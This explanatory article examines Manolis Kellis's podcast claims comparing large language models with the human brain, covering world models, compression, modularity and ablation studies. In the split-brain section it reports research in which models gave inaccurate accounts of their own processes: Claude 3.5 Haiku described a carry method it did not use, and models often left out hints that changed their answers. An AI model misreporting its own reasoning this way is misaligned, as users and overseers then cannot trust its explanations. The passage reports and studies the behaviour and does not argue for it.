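# Manolis Kellis on large language models, the human brain and the nature of intelligence

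## Who Manolis Kellis is, and what his comparison is about

Manolis Kellis is a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the Computational Biology Group. In long public conversations, especially one from April 2023, he has compared the human brain with large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The comparison concerns how much human knowledge language carries, whether intelligence needs a brain with many different parts, and what emotion and conscious experience add.

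Kellis was born in Athens in 1977 and took his doctorate at MIT. Before he turned to biology he worked on artificial intelligence, image recognition and robotics, according to the biography in *The Revolutionary Potential of AI with CSAIL Professor Manolis Kellis*, published by CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. He then became known for his work in genomics, where he compared the genomes of related species to find the stretches of DNA that have a function. He also co-led the US project to map the human epigenome, the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. His laboratory studies the brain's cells and genes, and one recent analysis covers 3.4 million cells from nearly 600 donors with Alzheimer's disease. Cognitive neuroscientists, by contrast, measure brains while people perceive, speak and decide, so Kellis is well informed about what the neocortex or the emotions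 contribute to thought, but he is not a specialist in it.

His own field shapes how he sees the matter. He told a Boston Globe podcast, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that the genome turned biology into "an information-based discipline", and he tends to describe living things as processors of information. He tells his students that "we are the descendants of the first digital computer", meaning that DNA stores heredity in discrete units, which cells can copy without the gradual degradation that would ruin an analogue signal. He also works with AI. His group builds Mantis, a platform that arranges documents, molecules and patient records by meaning on a map that people and AI systems can reason with.

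### The public record

The sources date from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2020, Kellis recorded four conversations with Lex Fridman, an MIT research scientist, for Fridman's long-form interview show, the Lex Fridman Podcast. Episode 113 covers genomes and evolution, episode 123 the origin of life and of ideas, episode 133 the biology of disease, and episode 142 the meaning of life, including about forty minutes on songs.

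Kellis already held the views in these early conversations in 2020, so they cannot be reactions to ChatGPT. In episode 113 he distinguishes two kinds of human inheritance. Genes pass "vertically" from parents to children, while ideas pass "horizontally" through teachers, books and the internet, into brains that stay malleable for two decades. He argues that a child from ancient Egypt who grew up today would turn out perfectly normal, because so much of what makes a modern person comes through culture. In episode 142 he defends his many hobbies by saying that they connect "your emotional self and your cognitive self". He calls this connection a prerequisite for thinking well, "at least in my view". He returns to both ideas when he talks about machines.

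The main source is *Manolis Kellis*, episode 373 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which came out on 21 April 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The episode is more than two and a half hours long. Its official page has a timed outline, with chapters on humans and AI, nature and nurture, AI alignment, and consciousness, but no transcript.

Readers mostly depend on machine transcripts for what Kellis said. For *Lexicap*, Karpathy ran Fridman's episodes through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and posted the results. Such transcripts are good enough for following an argument but risky to rely on for single words. In the transcript of episode 113, Mendel's pea experiments become "P experiments", and in a machine transcript of episode 142 the guest's name appears as "Kallis". Missing speaker labels are a bigger problem. In episode 113, praise for Twitter as a source on the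 coronavirus directly follows Kellis's advice about checking sources, and readers can tell only from context that Fridman is now talking.

Machine summaries are less direct evidence of Kellis's views. Summify's *Manolis Kellis*, an automatic digest of episode 373, describes AI as "currently only possessing a neocortex", but the wording is Summify's. The same caution applies to the MIT CSAIL podcast, a 43-minute conversation with the reporter Kara Miller that Podcast Addict (2025) dates to 4 January 2025. Its best-known line, that Kellis thinks artificial general intelligence has arrived, comes from the show note. Most recently, the programme of Imagination In Action, a conference at MIT on 9 and 10 April 2026, lists Kellis as a speaker in a session called "The Neuroscience of Intelligence". The entry shows that he was still speaking on the subject this year but doesn't describe his argument.

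Nearly all of this is unrehearsed speech. Kellis rounds his numbers, changes direction mid-sentence and rarely defines his terms, as anyone would over two hours. A fair test has to address the claim he is making without relying too much on his exact wording.

### How a large language model works

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Greece is", a well-trained LLM gives most of the probability to "Athens".

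The network begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so its first predictions are noise. During training, a program feeds it real text and checks the probability *p* it gave to the token that came next. The error is −log₂ *p*, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 1 bit, 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, and 1 gives zero. The program then works out, for all the parameters at once, which direction of change would lower the average error, and moves each one a small step that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If the network learns that Athens is the capital of Greece, or that a plural subject takes a plural verb, it does so because this reduced the error, not because someone typed it in.

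Good prediction often depends on words far back in the text. In "the bird that hatched outside our window two weeks ago has already", the most useful clue to the next word is "bird". Attention carries such information forward. At each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, so that a good match gives a high score, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, and passes the result on. Modern LLMs stack dozens of attention layers, alternating with layers that process each position separately. The parameters stay the same from one text to the next, but the network recomputes the attention weights for each text.

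At this stage the network only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues, and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Since 2024 the leading developers have also trained models at length on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, rewarding them for reaching the right result after pages of written working. GPT-4, the newest model when Kellis spoke in April 2023, came before that last step, so some of what he observed may hold only for models of its generation.

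The model receives a prompt, which consists of the user's text and any instructions from the developer. It extends the prompt one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before predicting the next. Its parameters do not change during this process. The wording of a prompt can considerably affect the quality of the answer, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model can't give a right one.

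### The parts of the brain

The neocortex, the part of the brain people most often compare to an LLM, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It is a few millimetres thick and handles much of perception, planning and language. It contains a minority of the brain's neurons, since the cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps to time and correct movement. Jeff Hawkins built a theory of intelligence on the neocortex, but he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* that he studies "only part of the brain".

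The subcortical regions lie beneath the cortex. Among them, the thalamus relays signals from the senses to the cortex, the basal ganglia help to select actions and learn from reward, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. "Limbic system" is the traditional name for a group of structures involved in emotion and memory, usually including the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, though anatomists disagree about its borders. Fish and reptiles have counterparts of many of these structures, and the older regions kept evolving alongside the cortex. The popular account associated with the term, in which evolution set an emotional mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one and then added a rational layer above both, is therefore wrong about how the brain evolved.

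The corpus callosum, a band of about 200 million nerve fibres, joins the left and right halves of the brain. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, a patient who sees a key only in the left half of the visual field may be unable to name it, yet can pick it out with the left hand. The signal has reached the right hemisphere, which controls that hand, but cannot cross to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

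Cases like this are the classic evidence for modularity, the division of a system into parts that do different jobs and can fail separately. Kellis's favourite example, which he gives in episode 142, is that people who lose their speech after damage to a language region can often still sing. He explains that singing uses the matching region on the other side of the brain. Clinicians have long known about the phenomenon, but his explanation oversimplifies it, since rhythm and familiar lyrics may account for much of the effect.

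### Performance, understanding, reasoning and consciousness

Whether an LLM is "intelligent" in the way a person is depends on what the word means. According to the notes for *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 3*, an episode of the Santa Fe Institute podcast Complexity, LLMs have "remarkably coherent communication skills", but it is unclear what this means for their intelligence. It helps to ask separately whether a system performs well, whether it understands, whether it reasons and whether it is conscious.

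Performance is the easiest to settle, because an examiner needs only the answers. The show note about artificial general intelligence is about performance. It is based on the claim that computers can do nearly every intellectual task that people can, and it doesn't explain how they do it.

Understanding is harder, because people disagree about what it requires. The cognitive scientist J. Mark Bishop, according to the notes to his interview on Pondering AI, holds that systems such as ChatGPT replicate human knowledge but understand nothing. He draws on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to match the symbols that come in to the symbols he should send out. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program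 is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, man and rulebook together, might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

Better test scores cannot settle that dispute, because the thought experiment already assumes perfect answers. Researchers can make more progress on the narrower question of whether a network has a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, and whether it uses that model to handle cases unlike any in its training text. This is the sense of "understanding" that experiments can help assess.

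Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on one another, but plenty of competent thought involves no such steps. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave Yascha Mounk the example of being told that either all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. Most men in our culture, Hinton said, immediately find the first version more natural, without working anything out. Antikythera's *Generality* compares this fast mode of thought with a chatbot's one-shot answer, and slow, effortful thought with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps. The steps help because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token given the text so far, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and lets it read its own partial results. The written steps may still be a poor guide to how the network produced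 the answer.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Consciousness and other mental capacities do not always occur together. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but could not pass any exam. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex can point to a light that they insist they do not see, so they perform the task without any experience that they can report. An LLM's fluent description of sadness is therefore weak evidence that it feels sad, particularly as its training text is full of such descriptions by people who did.

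Kellis makes three main claims in his comparison. First, human language stores knowledge about the world, so a network that learns to predict language also learns much of that knowledge. Second, an LLM is one network with one basic training task, whereas a human brain combines many parts that do different jobs. Third, people think with the emotions, drives and instincts of earlier evolution, which he calls their baggage. An LLM lacks this baggage, which he regards as a source of human creativity.

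## What a model learns from human language

In episode 373 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in April 2023, Kellis argued that each person's upbringing trains them on a different part of human culture, whereas ChatGPT was trained on "all of it". He concluded that it can probably emulate almost anyone, and that a few prompts are enough to locate a particular personality. He also noticed that it can restate a piece of science as a haiku without changing the content, so context, knowledge and form seem to be separable.

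Kellis sees vocabulary as a record of human psychology. Languages have words for kindness, anger and jealousy because people needed to talk about them, and a network that learns how the words are used also learns something about how people behave. His strongest claim is that the only way to predict the next word is to have a model of the world.

In episode 113 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2020, Kellis says that the evolution of language was his passion before he took up genomes, and that he looks up the origin of every new word he meets, such as "symposium", from the Greek for drinking together. He also calls speech "a huge funnel", because the speaker condenses a large amount of thought into a few words and the listener expands them into thoughts again, often different ones. He considers this ambiguity a strength because misunderstandings in his research meetings can lead to better ideas.

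Kellis does not believe that people think in words. In episode 142 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that he dreams in shapes and describes language as a projection of three-dimensional ideas onto one dimension. A single projection loses information, but many projections of one object can together determine its shape, which is how a CT scanner builds an image of a body from X-rays taken at different angles. Similarly, a network can learn about the world from text because millions of people have written about the same things, such as rain, money and grief. It can't learn from text what none of them put into words, such as much of bodily skill.

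Kellis illustrated the process with a thought experiment in the same episode. GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model at the time, and he imagined a larger successor, GPT-4, that had to take over all its knowledge. Copying the parameters across would not work, he reasoned. The simplest method would be for GPT-3 to produce every sentence it could and for the successor to learn from them, and he suggested that human language may do exactly this between brains. Developers now do something similar when they train one model on another's output, a technique called distillation. The parallel with people is weaker because a human listener draws on a lifetime of seeing and doing to expand a sentence, while a network trained only on text has to find the missing background in other text.

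### Prediction as compression

In the 2020 conversations, Kellis comes closest to the idea of compression when he uses the word "condensing" about speech between people. Describing an LLM's training as compression is therefore an interpretation of his view, though a natural one, because predicting a text well and storing it in few bits are mathematically the same task.

The cost of a text is the sum of the prediction errors at each token:

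cost in bits = Σ −log₂ *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

A method called arithmetic coding uses the network's probabilities to compress the text into a file of almost exactly this length, and anyone with a copy of the network can recover the text from it. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and "Canberra" is a single token. A network that has learned the fact might give "Canberra" a probability of 1/2, so the word takes 1 bit to encode. A network that hasn't learned it might give Sydney a higher probability and "Canberra" only 1/1024, so the word takes 10 bits. In this example, learning the fact makes the file 9 bits shorter.

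If the fact helps in a thousand places, it saves 9,000 bits. If it helps only once in the training text, it saves 9 bits, so there is little benefit in using parameters to store it. This is part of why LLMs are more reliable on common facts than on obscure ones. The same reasoning applies to Kellis's point about psychology. In a story where a man finds his wife's letters to a friend, a network that has learned when people tend to feel jealousy needs fewer bits to encode the word "jealous".

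A network can also lower its prediction error by memorising passages word for word, so researchers measure the error on text it has not seen. A low error there shows that the network has found regularities that carry over to new text, but not which ones.

### From prediction to a model of the world

This gap is a problem for the claim that predicting the next word requires a world model. Such a model would help, because a network that keeps track of who has the key in a detective story can better predict who opens the door. But good prediction does not prove that a network has a world model. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from a recorded cycle of 223 lunar months, without a physical theory of what caused them. A network that predicted every possible text perfectly would have to capture whatever those texts depend on, but training rewards only good average performance on the text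 developers supply.

The best-known evidence for Kellis's view comes from Othello, a two-player game of placing tiles on a 64-square board. Researchers trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites this as the cleanest demonstration of a world model, because a simple linear readout of the network's internal activity recovers the full board with more than 99% accuracy. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) adds that researchers could control the network's output by altering its internal representation of the board, and lists similar findings for chess and for space and time in large LLMs. It warns, however, that the tasks are too complex to show precisely which statistics in the data produce these representations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*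 (2025), which uses 132,588 championship games and nearly 24 million synthetic ones, also interprets the results as support for a learned world model.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which an LLM contains a world model if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its internal representations and those representations causally contribute to its predictions. In the study, LLMs receive a list of fruits ordered by a random walk over a hidden layout. They have to infer from the list which fruits are neighbours, then perform a different task on the layout, such as moving two steps in one direction. A few worked examples in the prompt lead them to use the inferred layout.

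Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied what a network relies on when it learns a new task from little data. They simulated planets orbiting stars, turned the positions into 10 million sequences, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

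The network predicted the force poorly. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and it returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions returned Newton's law every time.

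Vafa and colleagues also studied a network trained on Othello. Its top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but when they trained it on small new tasks, it often treated different boards as if they were the same, especially boards that allow the same next moves. It seemed to reconstruct just enough of the board to find a legal move. But predicting moves had taught it something useful about the board. When the new task was to say which colour had more tiles, the network that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

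*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to learn Newton's law partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded space. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out the force. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

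The outcome then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With only the last two, it represented the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With a hundred, it represented the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly (about 0.998). The short history produced something like Newton's account, and the long history something like Kepler's. The network predicted better with the long history, despite representing the force less well, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. But an ellipse is still a fact about the world, so the Keplerian network had learned a kind of model, one suited to continuing orbits.

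A network's model can also be much less coherent than its answers suggest. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa describes a network that he and his colleagues trained on directions through Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its output included nonexistent roads and diagonal shortcuts across the grid.

Kellis's phrase "only way" is therefore too strong. Training on prediction often produces internal models of the world, but it favours whatever makes the required predictions well enough, which may be a full model, a partial one or a patchwork of rules.

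These experiments used small networks that saw nothing but moves, routes or coordinates. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading LLMs of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor. Such models train on many texts that contain Newton's law, so training on a law evidently does not guarantee that a model will recognise where it applies. But the sample was small, and developers have released much stronger models since.

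### The work of many minds

The orbit network had to discover gravity from raw coordinates, whereas an LLM can learn about it from Newton's writing. This difference is central to Kellis's case. Human text contains observations and the concepts and explanations that people have already drawn from them.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, develop this idea much further than Kellis does. They argue that language offers compact representations of abstract concepts, developed by many minds over many generations. Number words are their clearest example. Hardly anyone could invent a system of exact numbers alone, but children readily learn one with their language, and people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live in a numerate culture. A network benefits in a similar way. It can learn from simple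 word frequencies that "morning" often follows "Good", but to predict recipes, quarrels and scientific papers it has to learn more of the structure behind them. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently powerful learner, human or machine, gets from language "a compressed model of the world", meaning the world as humans perceive and divide it up.

Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. They acknowledge that the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds. They also urge caution in comparing LLMs with people, because LLMs take in orders of magnitude more language than any person does.

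In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs organise this store of concepts as people do. They compared more than 40 models with ratings from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. For each model, they clustered words by the lists of numbers that represent them, then checked the clusters against the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

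The models did worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the distance between the word for an item and the word for its category was only weakly related to people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by adding the bits needed to specify an item's category to the average spread of items within a category. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and the researchers infer that LLMs compress more aggressively at the expense of nuance.

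There are three reasons to be cautious about that last inference. The study's clustering method minimises the spread within clusters, which is half of what the score measures, so it gave the machine clusters some advantage. The study also examines how models represent words, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical. Finally, the study uses "compression" to mean grouping concepts, whereas an LLM's training compresses text. A network can compress text into very few bits and still keep fine distinctions between birds, if those distinctions help it predict the text. The results therefore do not refute the argument of Lupyan and colleagues, but they count against assuming that models and people arrange concepts in the same way because they share a vocabulary.

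Kellis seems inclined to stress the likeness between LLMs and the brain. In his lecture slides *AI Today, Tomorrow, and Beyond* (Kellis, 2025), he points to similarities between brain activation maps and the internal representations of LLMs, and comments, "Perhaps expected, we both learn from context!" In the same slides he lists "language-only interactions" among the field's wrong turns and says that AI still needs causality and common sense, so by then he evidently did not regard text as enough for every purpose.

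### Knowledge, context and form

Kellis's point is that a user can change a text's form while keeping its topic, or change its topic while keeping its form. This holds even though some content is lost when a scientific paper is turned into a haiku, which has only 17 syllables. Whether the network itself separates form from topic depends on how it works internally.

There are signs that it does so in part. Shani and colleagues found that the layers that best sort words into categories reflect typicality less well than the input layer does, so different aspects of meaning are strongest at different depths. Lupyan and colleagues point to research on specialised circuits for grammatical agreement, and think a model probably uses quite different mechanisms for agreement and medical diagnosis. But they warn against concluding that its skill at diagnosis is independent of language.

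LLMs do not cleanly separate knowledge from the form or context in which it appears. Vafa and colleagues cite a finding from chemistry that LLMs make inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it is represented in different ways. The law that their own orbit network seemed to follow also changed with the sample of solar systems. A user can therefore change the form of an answer and keep its topic, but the knowledge in it may change too.

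As for emulating almost anyone, Lupyan and colleagues observe that nobody can now reliably tell a leading LLM's writing from a person's, but that LLMs' writing as a whole is more uniform than people's. So a model can pass for a person without matching the variety in how people write, at least until a prompt moves it away from its usual style. Sounding like a particular person also does not show that the model could predict that person's opinions or choices.

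### Whose culture is "all of it"?

Language models learn from only part of human culture. Their training text comes mostly from the web, books and computer code, and leaves out nearly all private conversation. Many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little written literature, so most of what their speakers pass on by word of mouth never reaches a model. OpenAI did not publish the composition of GPT-4's training data.

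If, as Lupyan and colleagues argue, the vocabulary of every language holds thousands of abstractions that its speakers have already worked out, a model trained on little text in a language may miss some of its concepts as well as facts about its speakers. A user can ask for the view of a farmer whose language has little written literature, but the model can draw only on its training text, and outsiders may have written much of the text about such farmers.

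In episode 113, Kellis says that a sentence's effect depends on the culture the listener grew up in, so a translator may need quite different words or a different sentence structure to produce the same reaction in a French person as in a Russian. A model that has learned mostly from English can write correct sentences in dozens of languages and still describe the world largely as English speakers see it.

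## One network and a brain of many parts

In episode 373 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2023, Kellis thought that learning from text was not enough and that AI needed much more reasoning, logic, causality and explicit knowledge. He allowed that some intelligence may be truly emergent in language models, meaning it arises in training without anyone programming it. He cited *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, and doubted that a single model captures such a society.

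Minsky's society is made up of agents, each a process too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents. Begin picks a spot for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add depends on Find, Get and Put. Agents can also compete, as when Wrecker, which knocks towers down, takes over from Builder. No agent understands towers, and the child's skill lies in how the agents are organised.

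Four weeks before the episode came out, OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT. They let the model write a request to another program, such as a web search or a calculator, and receive the result as text in its prompt. Kellis saw web search and plug-in modules as steps towards Minsky's society. He also wanted new designs, some inspired by the brain and some unlike it.

Kellis had been more confident in 2020 that size mattered. In episode 142 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that GPT-3 had the same architecture as GPT-2, "just more of it", but could do far more. He said humans likewise have the cognitive architecture of the great apes on a larger scale, so general intelligence might only need "a ton more hardware". He also argued that because only a small fraction of our roughly 20,000 genes encode cognitive functions, most of the brain's abilities must emerge as it develops. He thought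 a neural network could go beyond its programmers' instructions in the same way.

The human cortex has more than twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, on a broadly similar plan. But the ape brain that evolution enlarged already had many specialised parts, so the comparison with apes doesn't show that enlarging a uniform network makes it intelligent. Whether Kellis's remarks of 2020 and 2023 conflict depends on whether training divides a large network into parts with different jobs. If it does, size could itself produce something like a society.

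### Explanations from the wrong half

One of Kellis's examples in 2023 was damage to the corpus callosum, the band of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut it. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so he made up a reason that fitted the information it had, apparently without noticing.

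Researchers still dispute how divided such patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in their visual field, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. They concluded that the surgery had split perception but not consciousness. Critics suspect that the halves may still exchange some information through deeper pathways, or by one half noticing what the other makes the body do. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that a small intact section of the corpus callosum can keep the two halves fully integrated. The degree of separation therefore varies with the surgery, but the patient's story about the shovel still needs explaining.

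LLMs can also plausibly describe a process that did not take place. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The model had learned to add and to describe addition from different evidence, and nothing in its training required its description to match its method.

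Another Anthropic team that year gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The parallel with the patient is looser here, because he explained his choice after making it, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer and can use what it has written. The reasoning may therefore help produce the answer and still leave out something decisive.

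### Switching parts off

A model's description of how it works is unreliable, so researchers need another way to find its parts. Kellis proposed removing pieces of a model and seeing what it can no longer do. Researchers call this ablation, and it resembles how neurologists learn from brain damage.

Brain damage can impair language while leaving reasoning intact. Some patients with severe aphasia, who can hardly produce or follow a sentence, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. Brain imaging also suggests that language and reasoning are separate. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a brain network that responds selectively to language. It also reports that an LLM's internal representations can be used to predict this network's response to new sentences. If an LLM resembled only this network, Kellis would be right to look elsewhere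 for reasoning.

Early ablation studies found units in LLMs that matter for language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) recounts how AlKhamissi and colleagues applied to LLMs a test that brain-imaging researchers use to locate the language network. Ablating the units it picked out significantly impaired performance on language tasks. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) searched a Llama 3 model for neurons involved in grammar. Disabling 5,228 of its 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time on average.

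Such results don't prove that the units belong to a language system. Setting a neuron to zero can put a network into a state it never enters in normal use, and its performance on every task may then get worse. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection and suggests that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have removed outlier neurons, whose loss harms a model generally.

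Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, largely avoid the problem by using pairs of nearly identical questions, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron they calculated

importance = (activity on the original question − activity on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron that is equally active on both questions scores zero, however active it is. So does a neuron whose activity changes without affecting the answer.

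They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (for example, whether an object floats) and social reasoning (for example, what someone feels after losing a competition). In people, each domain draws mainly on a different brain network. For each task, the researchers replaced the activity of the most important 0.1% of neurons with the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative question. They then measured how much the model's accuracy fell on the other tasks.

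| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks in the domain | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (percentage points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

After the researchers ablated language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. After they ablated neurons for physical reasoning, the models drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Neurologists see similar patterns in patients.

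Shared vocabulary could have produced the groups, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-2, a 2019 model that represents the meanings of such words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else, but it did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. That separation seems to depend on being able to do the tasks.

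Han and colleagues explain the division as a way to avoid interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to rule out suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this, the different kinds of information would be hard to keep apart, and learning about motives could damage what the model had learned about bullets. Neuroscientists have also suggested that specialisation saves the brain energy. LLM training doesn't penalise models for activating more neurons, so pressure to save energy cannot be necessary for modularity.

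This is the best evidence against a simple contrast between one network and a brain of many parts, but the modules are loose. The neurons for the three kinds of reasoning sit in the same middle and late layers. Two tasks from the same domain shared only 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Many of the tasks have never been tried on people in a brain scanner, so their assignment to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. The models answered by predicting the next token, so the study doesn't cover reasoning that runs for pages.

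Other lesion studies give more reason for caution. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched seven older models for attention components whose removal would make the model imitate a chosen type of aphasia when retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, but such a search can succeed even if the model has no part resembling the corresponding brain region. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *What happens when you damage a language model's brain*, instead damaged five models and scored the results with a clinical-style test. Every type of symptom could appear, but in proportions very different from those in patients.

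Activity alone is also a poor guide to what a part does. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a finding that neurons chosen for their strong response to one language, such as French, may hardly be needed to use it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 17 models and found that disabling neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all of them. In other comparisons, which language appeared to have its own neurons, and how clearly separate they were, depended on how the researchers measured importance. Brain imaging has the same weakness, because a scan shows that a region is active during a task but not that the task needs it.

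### Why "experts" are not brain modules

Some LLMs have parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many alternative blocks of neurons, the "experts", and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. If *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight the router gives it, the layer computes

output = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

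Developers adopted the design mainly for efficiency, as Han and colleagues note, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The router chooses again for every token at every layer that has experts, so a single sentence may pass through dozens of experts. Developers usually also train the router to spread the work evenly, a goal unrelated to dividing up mental abilities. An expert may end up handling punctuation or a family of word endings, although the name suggests a specialist in a field such as mathematics or linguistics.

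Han and colleagues found modules in models without such experts, so a network can specialise without built-in divisions. Developers can still train experts to match brain networks. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study that did this, making the model easier to interpret and steer while keeping its reasoning performance.

In all these designs, the same training signal still shapes every part of the LLM, whereas parts of the brain seem to learn in different ways, the basal ganglia from reward and the cerebellum from errors in movement. Minsky's agents can also pursue conflicting aims, so an LLM may have a division of labour without being the kind of society he described.

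### From missing parts to "AGI achieved"

Kellis sounded much more satisfied with AI by January 2025, when he argued on an MIT CSAIL podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, according to the show note. The note adds that computers are rapidly taking on physical tasks as well as intellectual ones, but it does not define AGI more fully or mention logic, causality or a society of mind.

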